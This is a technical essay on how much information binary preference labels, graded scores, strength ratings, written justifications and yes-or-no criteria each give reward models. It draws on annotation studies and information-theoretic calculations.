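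The paper's training method finds labels that conflict with those on similar responses and leaves out a share equal to the estimated noise rate. In the main test, the researchers converted scores for single responses into good or bad labels and flipped 20 percent of them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the method reduced the average squared error from 0.089 to 0.057. But the researchers flipped labels at fixed rates, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles noise that depends on the response, which is the kind they developed it for.

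The method also assumes that correct labels are more consistent with one another than wrong ones. According to the paper, this assumption can fail when noise resembles a real pattern. If most annotators miss a false citation and one expert catches it, the expert's label conflicts with the rest, and the filter could discard it as noise.

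## When a graded judgment carries more than a binary one

Two annotators who both prefer memo A to memo B give the same binary label, even if one thinks A is slightly better and the other thinks it is far better. A graded judgment records that difference. It can be a score for each memo, such as 4 and 3 out of 5, or a preference with a strength, such as "A is slightly better". Both kinds show which memo is better and by how much, but only scores show how good each memo is. Scores of 5 and 4 have the same gap as scores of 2 and 1, though the first two memos may be ready to send and the other two aren't.

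Two scores therefore give information about both the gap in quality between the responses and their average level. If the two responses vary in quality independently, and the errors in their scores are also independent, the information splits evenly between the gap and the level. Responses to the same prompt are usually similar in quality, so more of the information is about the level. Information about the level helps in deciding whether a response is good enough, but ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't use it.

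Scores also depend on how lenient the annotator is. Leniency cancels out when one person scores both responses, but not when a developer compares one person's 4 with another person's 3.

### A grade and a choice from the same impression

To compare the two formats at equal noise, suppose an annotator forms an impression of the gap, which is the true gap plus an error, and that gaps and errors both follow normal distributions. One form asks for the impression on a very fine scale, and the other asks only which response is better. If two annotators' impressions of the same pairs have a correlation of ρ, they agree on direction with probability

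a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Agreement of 70 percent therefore means a correlation ρ of about 0.59. In this model, ρ is also the share of the variation in impressions that comes from the true gaps, and a fine grade carries −½ log₂(1 − ρ) bits about the gap. At 70 percent agreement, binary and graded judgments compare as follows.

| What the information is about | Binary label, in bits | Fine grade, in bits |
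|---|---|---|
| The gap, direction and size together | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Which response is better | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Which response another annotator would choose | 0.12 | 0.18 |

A graded judgment carries more information than a binary one even about which response is better, because the grade shows how reliable the direction is. The direction is right 72 percent of the time when the impression is half a standard deviation from zero and 99 percent of the time when it is two standard deviations from zero, but a binary label does not distinguish these cases.

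The advantage of graded judgments over binary ones grows as annotators become more accurate. At 60 percent agreement, a grade carries 0.27 bits about the gap between the two items, while its direction alone (which item is preferred) carries 0.16 bits. At 80 percent agreement, the grade carries 1.19 bits and the direction 0.55. The direction can never carry more than 1 bit because it has only two possible values.

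### How many levels a scale needs

A real rating scale has only a handful of levels, so a grade can only approximate an annotator's impression. The same problem arises when a continuous signal is converted to a digital one. *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion* (Max, 1960) gives the best way to replace a normally distributed signal with a fixed number of values, along with the average squared error that remains. For a signal with a variance of 1, that error is 0.363 with two values.

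Max's errors also apply to very noisy annotators, because the information a grade carries about the gap is then proportional to the share of the variance in impressions that the grade preserves, which is 1 minus Max's error.

| Levels | Error | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.363 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.190 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.118 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.080 | 92% |
| 8 | 0.035 | 97% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra levels. Cabral Farias and Brossier (2013), in *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation*, prove that when a scale has many levels, the Fisher information lost falls exponentially with the number of bits used to record each measurement, so going from 64 to 128 levels would add very little information.

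These percentages are the best possible for each number of levels, and scales reach them only when annotators draw the lines between levels in the best places. The best three-level scale puts 46 percent of near-equal pairs in the middle. If annotators put only 10 percent there, the scale keeps about 70 percent of the information, not much more than a binary label. The percentages also depend on the shape of the error distribution. With the logistic errors of the Bradley-Terry model, an exact report of the annotator's impression would have a Fisher information of 1/3 about a small gap. A binary label has 0.25, which is 75 percent of that.

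Strength ratings help much more on lopsided pairs. If 90 percent of annotators would choose A and errors are again normal, a binary label keeps 34 percent of the Fisher information about the gap, because nearly every label is the same. Max's four-level scale keeps 70 percent, because annotators who all choose A can still differ over whether it is slightly or much better. Strength ratings are more useful to a developer who wants to know how bad a serious mistake is than to one who only wants to order the responses.

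### Whether people judge as well when they give a number

The assumption of equal noise often fails for scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to online workers, with 100 people per task. Five tasks had known answers, such as the area of a circle or the distance between two cities. The other two asked for ratings of advertising taglines and search results. Each person was randomly assigned either to give numbers or to see the same items in pairs and say which was larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

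The table covers the five tasks with known answers. Its last two columns use the normal model to give rough estimates of how much information the two original numbers would carry about both the size and the direction of the difference.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error from scores | Bits about the difference, one comparison | Bits about the difference, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
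| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Direct comparison gave fewer errors than scoring in every task. On the two tasks without known answers, people also disagreed slightly less when comparing. But fewer errors about which item is greater don't always mean more information. For circles and ages, the scores were accurate enough that their information about the size of the differences would outweigh the extra mistakes, whereas for distances the scores were nearly useless.

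Comparing was also faster, taking 27 to 73 percent of the median time for scoring, partly because annotators make one choice instead of assigning two numbers. Comparisons did better per minute of work in all five rows.

These results are consistent with the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about what the data describe. A comparison derived from two scores therefore can't carry more information than the scores do. The inequality doesn't apply to a comparison made directly, which is a new measurement with its own errors. For example, a person looking at two circles side by side can see which is larger without estimating either area. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare by first scoring.

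The inequality applies to a preference with a strength rating because deleting the rating leaves a binary label. The graded preference therefore carries at least as much information as that label. Asking for a rating could still do harm if it made annotators slower or changed which response they chose.

When two responses are nearly equal and annotators' errors are normally distributed, a binary label carries 64 percent of the information in an equally noisy graded difference. The binary label is therefore more informative if its noise has a standard deviation at least 20 percent smaller than that of the graded difference. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of labels. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the estimation errors from scores and comparisons shrink at the same rate, apart from constant factors, as labels accumulate.

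Shah and colleagues (2014) also estimated the items' values from five workers at a time. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes it was 0.444 and 0.508, and for spelling the two were almost equal. However, the researchers first rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, which removed the absolute level and scale that scores provide and comparisons don't.

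### Scores and preferences for AI responses

The advantage of comparing is harder to find when people judge AI responses than when they judge circles. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of responses in two formats. In one, they scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose A, B or neither, and marked the difference as small or large. Two people judged every pair, and each used both formats at different times.

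Annotators agreed about as much when giving scores as when giving preferences with strengths. Weighted kappa, which treats near misses as partial agreement, was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for preferences. When the researchers reduced both formats to A, B or neither, two annotators gave the same verdict on 54 percent of pairs with scores (kappa 0.38) and 59 percent with preferences (kappa 0.40).

However, the same person reached the same verdict in both formats on only 60 percent of pairs, and the pairs that divided annotators in one format mostly did not divide them in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. Random variation could also explain much of this, since two people using the same format agreed about as often as one person did with themselves across formats. To separate the explanations, some annotators would have to judge the same pairs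 twice in the same format.

The researchers also pooled all four judgments of each pair, and Krippendorff's alpha rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. The extra judgments may still have been useful, because alpha measures how well single judgments agree, and an average of four can be much more reliable than an average of two at the same alpha.

In one study of AI-generated video, scoring videos seemed to produce more agreement than comparing them. For *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators agreed 77.3 percent of the time when they passed or failed single videos (kappa 0.49) and 54.7 percent when they compared two (kappa 0.35). The comparison figures imply chance agreement of only about 30 percent, which requires at least four possible verdicts, so part of the difference may come from the number of options. Annotators may also agree less on comparisons because two videos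 made from the same prompt can be nearly equal in quality even when both clearly pass.

Lian and colleagues make good use of the absolute level by treating every video that passed as better than every video that failed, even when the prompts differ. This turns 100 passes and 100 failures into 10,000 training pairs, although the pairs still contain at most 200 bits from the annotators.

### Training reward models on strengths

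According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), annotators for Meta's Llama 3 could rate a response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. In training, the developers treated the top two ratings as the same and discarded pairs with the other two.

Liu and colleagues propose turning each grade into a number between 0 and 1 for the share of people who prefer the first response. "Slightly better" might become 0.75. They assume that grades are right on average, so if 80 percent of people prefer the first response, the grades for that pair average 0.8. Binary labels average 0.8 only if 80 percent of annotators give a 1 and the rest give a 0, which makes the variance 0.16. If annotators can also give a 0.5, they could reach the same average by giving a 1 in 60 percent of cases and a 0.5 in the rest, which lowers the variance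 to 0.06. They prove that a model trained on finer grades of this kind is less able to fit the noise in its labels.

In the experiment, the researchers used a large reward model to produce the shares, then drew labels from them at different levels of detail. They trained two small language models as reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons outside the training data.

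| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact shares | 81.9% | 87.0% |

As in Max's calculation, the third level helped most. On pairs like those in training, the choice of labels made almost no difference.

These grades, however, came from a simulated annotator that was given the share of people who preferred A and always chose one of the two grades nearest that share, so a finer scale automatically meant less noise. A real annotator knows mainly their own opinion. If 80 percent of people strongly prefer A and 20 percent strongly prefer B, honest grades will be almost as scattered as binary labels.

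*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used human grades from two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which record preferences on a seven-level scale. The reward model predicts the gap between two responses' rewards, and six thresholds divide the gaps into seven ranges, one for each level. Training sets the thresholds along with the model, so nobody has to decide in advance how much larger the gap should be for "significantly better" than for "slightly better".

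Most of their tests compare this method with others that also use preference strengths, such as one that requires a wider score gap for stronger preferences. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in 7 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. These comparisons provide evidence about how to use strengths, but don't establish whether strengths are worth collecting.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 made 433 errors on RewardBench with ordinary Bradley-Terry training on binary labels, and 282 with the threshold method. The average score gap on those errors also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in errors is better evidence than the smaller gap, because the threshold method penalizes large thresholds. That penalty probably keeps all its scores closer together, so its mistakes would look smaller even if they were just as serious. The test also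 covers only one model and one dataset, which is a narrow basis for a general claim.

The trained model predicted the exact level for 30 percent of 448 held-out pairs and came within one level for 73 percent. When the researchers deliberately shifted labels by one level, the model's RewardBench average stayed close to the original 84.3 percent, even with every label shifted. The exact meaning of each level may therefore matter little, as long as annotators who use the levels differently do so consistently.

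### When adding up grades makes a ranking worse

However, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that binary labels can rank items better than grades. In their setting, people compare two items and say how strongly they prefer one. One ranking method adds up the grades, so that "much better" might count as two votes and "slightly better" as one. The other ignores strength and counts wins. With enough comparisons, counting wins makes fewer ranking errors, and its error rate falls exponentially faster.

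The result depends on how the model generates strengths. The gap between two items affects which one a person prefers, but given that preference, its strength comes from the same distribution for every pair. "Much better" is then as common between nearly equal items as between items of very different quality, so the graded label carries no more information about the gap than the binary one.

Adding up such grades gives some votes extra weight at random. If half of all votes count once and half count twice, the effect on near-equal items is like losing 10 percent of the labels. With four strengths, worth one to four votes, the loss can reach 36 percent. This loss occurs because the estimator treats the grades as vote counts. An estimator fitted to the model would ignore the strengths and do exactly as well as counting wins.

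The conclusion reverses in the normal model from earlier in this section, because strength in that model reflects the gap. Adding up fine grades is then the best way to estimate the gap, and counting wins keeps only 64 percent of the information about a small one. Resolving the dispute therefore depends on whether the strengths people report follow the gap.

Xu and colleagues tested the two methods on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. For each pair of popular films, they took the people who had given the two films different ratings, used 70 percent of them to decide which film was better, then checked how often the other 30 percent agreed. Counting wins predicted the preferences of that 30 percent more accurately, and the difference was far too consistent to be due to chance.

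However, this test favors counting wins by design. Suppose 60 percent of people rate film A one star higher and 40 percent rate film B three stars higher. Adding up the differences picks B, which has the higher average rating. Counting wins picks A, which the test marks as correct because it defines the correct answer as the film most people prefer. A developer who cares how much people dislike a response might reasonably prefer to add up the differences.

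A dataset with several graded judgments per pair could show whether strengths follow the gap. If they don't, people who choose the less popular response will state the same average strength as those who choose the more popular one, whatever the size of the gap. The normal model predicts that the majority's impressions will be stronger on average, and that the difference will widen with the gap. They would be about 1.3 times as strong as the minority's on pairs that split 60 to 40, and about three times as strong on pairs that split 90 to 10.

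The same data could set the weights. If "slightly better" matches the reference order 60 percent of the time and "much better" 90 percent, the log odds of a match are 0.41 and 2.20, so one strong preference should count for about five slight ones. If both match it 75 percent of the time, they should count the same.

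## What a written judgment adds

A lawyer comparing memos A and B could record "B is better" or "B is better because A cites a repealed statute". Both records contain the same preference label, but the second also identifies the feature that decided the choice.

The memos probably also differ in length, tone and structure, and the label alone doesn't show which difference mattered. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People guess that the student wanted small classes, not a name near the start of the alphabet. A standard Bradley-Terry model treats every difference it can represent as an equally plausible cause, so it needs many more choices to rule out the unlikely ones.

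### A search among 16 features

Suppose one of 16 features decides all of the lawyer's choices, and the learner assigns equal probability to each. The learner then has log₂ 16, or 4 bits, of uncertainty about which feature it is. A reason that correctly names the feature removes all 4 bits after one pair.

With labels alone, the learner has to narrow down the features by elimination. The most informative first pair has A ahead on eight features and B ahead on the other eight. If the lawyer picks B, the eight features that favor A are ruled out. The next pair should split the remaining eight into four and four, and so on until one is left. This takes four error-free labels, and no method can guarantee success with fewer, because each label carries at most 1 bit.

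With noisy labels, the search takes more of them. The table shows the minimum number of labels needed for near-certain success, which is 4 bits divided by the most information one label can carry.

| Label accuracy | Bits per label, at most | Labels needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 15 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 34 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 138 |

These minimums assume that someone can find or write pairs that split the remaining features evenly. If each feature favors A or B at random, even a perfect annotator has to label nine pairs before the learner has a 95 percent chance of isolating the right feature. Some features also rarely differ within a pair. If only 2 percent of pairs contain exactly one memo that cites a repealed statute, a thousand labels include only about 20 where that fault could have affected the choice.

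If B was ahead on half the features, the verdict "B is better" already carries one of the four bits, and the reason adds the other three.

Real experts weigh several features at once, which limits what one reason can show. The lawyer's explanation shows that the repealed statute outweighed whatever A did better in this pair, but not whether a repealed statute is worse than a missed deadline.

### Why length is a poor measure

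A written explanation can have far more entropy than a label. *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that ordinary text has roughly 1 bit per token, so a 60-token explanation holds about 60 bits. But it can't carry more than 4 bits about which of 16 features decided the choice, because there were only 4 bits of uncertainty to remove. Most of the rest is wording, such as the choice between "A cites a repealed statute" and "the Act that A relies on is no longer in force", which would be equally useful to a learner who understands both.

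A longer explanation can carry more information if it covers other questions, such as how serious the fault is or which statute replaced the old one.

A reason also adds less when the learner could have guessed it. If one feature has an 85 percent chance of being the cause and each of 15 others has a 1 percent chance, the learner's uncertainty is only 1.2 bits, so naming the feature can't add more than that.

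### Reasons that are wrong or invented

Mistakes reduce the information in a reason, but a partly reliable reason can still carry a lot. Suppose the lawyer names the right one of 16 features 80 percent of the time and otherwise names one of the other 15 at random. The reason carries 2.5 bits about the deciding feature. Even at 50 percent accuracy it carries about 1 bit, as much as a perfect, well-chosen label. A generic reason such as "B is clearer and more helpful" may carry almost nothing beyond the verdict.

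People can also give sincere reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position and they described differences in the stockings instead.

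Wu ran a similar test with AI responses. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs. For four of those pairs, the next page showed the response the worker had rejected, labeled it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Language models sorted the 200 justifications by content, with some checking by hand.

| Justification | Share |
|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 9% |
| Fitted the response they had rejected | 21% |
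| Fitted the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Too generic to match either | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other response as specific and accurate for saying how bright the morning star is, although that response also wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

The experiment doesn't show how often annotators invent reasons in ordinary work, where nobody swaps the responses. The page also displayed only the swapped response, which made it easy to write about that one. In practice, the generic answers may be the more common problem. About a third of the justifications still reflected the real choice, even though the participants had the wrong response in front of them, so the reasons did carry meaningful information.

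An invented reason is a problem for predicting the lawyer's next choice, because a developer needs the reason that actually influenced this one. It matters less for finding out which memo is better, because the developer can check whether the statute has been repealed. If it has, the observation is useful even if the lawyer noticed it only after choosing. Suppose a label alone is 80 percent accurate, and labels whose reasons pass a check are 95 percent accurate. On pairs where the reason passes, the information about which memo is better then rises from 0.28 to 0.71 bits per label.

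The learner must also be able to use the reason. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training has no input for an explanation, so adding one changes nothing unless the developer changes the method. Language models can process explanations, but they don't always use them. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models failed to fully incorporate outside feedback. Neither the models' confidence nor the complexity of the reasoning explained this failure, and different sampling strategies reduced it only modestly.

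### Experiments with feedback in words

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. A language model first proposed ten features for each topic, such as privacy for dilemmas and emotional depth for films. Each participant then made 20 choices. After each choice, one group saw three statements about what the choice suggested they liked and could keep or remove each one. Another group could change the strength of each statement on a five-step scale.

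The researchers predicted each person's choices from that person's other choices, with and without the feedback. The table shows how much adding the feedback changed accuracy.

| Feedback | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove statements | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change their strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The loss of 0.7 points is consistent with no effect. Both predictions used the same choices, but reading and editing up to 60 statements took extra time, and the experiment can't show whether people would have done better to spend that time on more choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues give median session lengths of about 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films, but these medians combine all the groups. The feedback's advantage shrank as the learner saw more choices.

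Participants edited statements that a model had written, which is much more restricted than writing free text. Keeping or removing three statements can carry at most 3 bits per choice, and setting three strengths can carry almost 7. The keep-or-remove format had the larger gain on dilemmas, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

A larger improvement came before participants gave any feedback. Describing the options by the ten proposed features, instead of ten random combinations of the same data, raised accuracy by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This improvement came from information already in the language model about why people choose things.

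In the film experiment, participants who kept or removed statements clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one based on choices alone, but the preferred summary predicted their choices no better. An annotator's approval of a written explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is informative.

#### Designing molecules

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) tested text feedback on a search problem. A language model proposed molecules that might bind to one of six proteins, and software scored each one for predicted binding and suitability as a drug, with higher scores being better. The model then received feedback and tried again.

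| Feedback | Average score over six proteins |
|---|---|
| Full text | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| None, keeping the best of many attempts | 8.13 |
| Text shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

The binary signal was hardly better than no feedback. Shuffled text was worse than none, so the benefit came from the content of the text rather than the amount.

The average advantage of full text over binary feedback depends heavily on one protein, where full text scored 10.62 and binary feedback 5.86. Without that protein, the average advantage falls from 1.74 to 1.14. On another protein, the advantage was only 0.36, well within the variation between runs.

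Besides reasons for a verdict, the text also included measured chemical properties, details of the predicted binding and comparisons with known compounds from databases. The result is strong evidence that useful measurements help a language model search, but weaker evidence about what an expert's one-sentence explanation would add. The versions appear to have run for the same number of rounds. Software produced all the feedback, so there was no annotator time to match across versions.

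Lee and colleagues explain the advantage by comparing text to a gradient, which shows which way to move, whereas a binary verdict shows only whether the last step helped. Under idealized assumptions, they prove that the number of steps doesn't grow with the number of dimensions if each critique reveals the full direction, and grows in proportion to it if each critique reveals one dimension. They compare this with blind search, where the number of steps grows exponentially. That comparison overstates what language gains over well-chosen pairs, because the limit that Canal and colleagues proved for such pairs grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

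Wrong text lowered scores in some cases. For three proteins, Lee and colleagues shuffled only part of the feedback. On one of them, shuffling a quarter cut the score from 10.19 to 8.16, close to the 8.00 reached with binary feedback. The average score over the three proteins was lower with a quarter shuffled than with half, which suggests that chance had a large effect.

#### When explanations made training worse

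The clearest counterexample is *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), in which annotators compared pairs of AI responses and wrote justifications for their preferences. The researchers trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on the same set of about 6,800 pairs. One version learned to write a justification and then name the better response, while the other learned only to name it.

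The model trained on justifications scored 88.1 percent on RewardBench, and the one trained on labels alone scored 90.0 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model could learn what makes a response better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations. They add that the dataset was small and the justifications had no fixed structure.

The result is less discouraging when broken down by subject. On difficult chat comparisons, the category closest to the training data, justifications raised accuracy from 80.0 to 82.2 percent. The largest loss was on math and code, where accuracy fell from 90.9 to 84.9 percent. Explanations of what makes a good chat response may have been poor guides to whether a program works. The comparison matched the pairs but again did not match the time annotators spent, and matching it would have favored labels alone even more.

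*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024) reports the opposite result, that explanations make training more data-efficient. But a language model wrote those explanations from existing preference data, so they add no new information from the annotators. They may still make the labels easier to learn from.

#### From "something is wrong" to "here is the fix"

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) varied how much the feedback revealed. A model inserted an error into answers to difficult questions, mostly about math and code, and a smaller and a larger model then revised the answers. The table shows how often the revision fixed the error.

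| Feedback | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 86% |
| A problem exists | 60% | 90% |
| What the problem is | 66% | 93% |
| How to fix it | 81% | 96% |

More specific feedback helped both models. The larger model gained less because it could already find most of the errors, just as a reason the learner could have guessed adds few bits. Every revision used one piece of feedback, so the comparison held the number of pieces constant. The feedback came from the model that had inserted the error, so it was nearly always right and took no human time. Feedback from busy experts would probably help less.

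Don-Yehiya and colleagues also looked at cases where the larger model fixed the error with feedback but not without it. An AI judge comparing the two revisions chose the fixed one only 55 percent of the time, so an experiment that relies on such a judge could miss much of the benefit of written feedback.

#### The cost of writing a reason

None of these experiments compared an hour of labels with an hour of labels and explanations. Whether explanations are worth the time probably depends on how long the comparison takes. If an annotator needs ten seconds to choose and a minute to explain, each explanation takes as long as six more labels. At 80 percent accuracy, six labels carry at most 1.7 bits about the deciding feature, so only a specific reason could provide more information. When the comparison takes over an hour, as it did for GDPval's experts, who also wrote justifications, a few extra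 minutes for a reason add little to the total time.

### Written criteria with yes-or-no answers

Written criteria fall between a label and free text. An expert writes in advance what a good response should contain, and graders answer yes or no to each item. Each answer still carries at most 1 bit, but it is about a stated property of the response.

Experts can agree almost perfectly on whether a piece of work meets a given criterion. For *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional work with drawings, maps and other visual files, three experts graded AI-produced work on 50 tasks. Two experts gave the same verdict on 99.8 percent of criteria, compared with 57.6 percent expected by chance. About 70 percent of the verdicts were passes, so one expert's verdict carried roughly 0.86 bits of information about another's verdict on the same criterion. A GDPval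 preference label carries about 0.13 bits about which piece of work another expert would choose.

Agreement was much lower in an evaluation by Redpine, a company that sells access to scientific literature. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026), three biomedical experts checked whether AI answers stated certain required claims. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for whether an answer stated a claim, and 0.49 when the experts also distinguished contradicting a claim from not addressing it. If answers stated about three quarters of the claims, an alpha of 0.53 corresponds to raw agreement of about 82 percent.

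The difference probably comes from what the graders had to decide. Singh and colleagues attribute their graders' near-unanimity to objective checks, such as whether a computed value falls within a stated tolerance or a required field is present. Redpine's experts had to interpret prose, and they mostly disagreed about whether an answer stated a claim or failed to address it. For example, one required claim was that stroke risk rises in a graded way with frailty. If an answer says only that the frailest patients have more strokes, one expert might count the claim as stated and another might not.

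The experts may also have disagreed because they sometimes worked outside their specialties, as all three judged the same questions from four medical fields. Alpha ranged from 0.75 for sepsis to 0.20 for immunology, although the immunology figure rests on only 16 claims. Dorm and Vesterbacka had set minimum values of 0.80 and 0.667 in advance. Agreement fell short of both, so they declined to call their AI judges adequate.

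The selection of criteria also helped raise the higher figure, because Singh and colleagues used only the more heavily weighted criteria in their agreement study and removed some redundant checks that good work had passed. So breaking a judgment into small questions isn't enough to produce agreement. Redpine's alpha is only a little above the kappa of 0.43 for whole-report preferences in the deep-research study, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

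#### What a list of criteria leaves out

The 99.8 percent measures agreement about whether the work met each criterion, not about whether the criteria were right or how much each should count. In the MKA benchmark, one expert settled most of those questions before grading began, and another reviewed the task. The first expert spent three to eight hours on each task, including solving it and writing an average of 71 criteria. If three other experts had written their own lists, they might have disagreed about as much as experts do when they choose between two reports.

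A legal memo could cite the right statute, state the correct deadline and calculate the damages properly, yet not give its advice until page nine. If the list of criteria has no item about where the advice appears, two graders will agree on every criterion and both miss the problem. Agreement rates can't detect this kind of shared mistake, which here comes from the list itself.

Suppose the criteria correctly identify the better memo on 60 percent of pairs and produce a tie on the rest. They then carry an average of 0.6 bits per pair about which memo is better, more than twice the 0.278 bits of a preference label with 80 percent accuracy. But on tied pairs the criteria carry no information, however many experts apply them, while a preference label may still carry 0.278 bits.

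Criteria also become less informative as AI systems improve. Singh and colleagues found that a set of older models consistently passed 6,396 of their 14,284 criteria. Newer models passed more than 95 percent of those 6,396, so a typical verdict on these criteria has an entropy below 0.29 bits.

A developer could use preference labels and written reasons to find criteria missing from a scoring list. Experts would compare pairs of memos that score equally on the existing criteria and explain their choices. If they keep choosing the same kind of memo and several mention buried advice, the developer can add a criterion for it.
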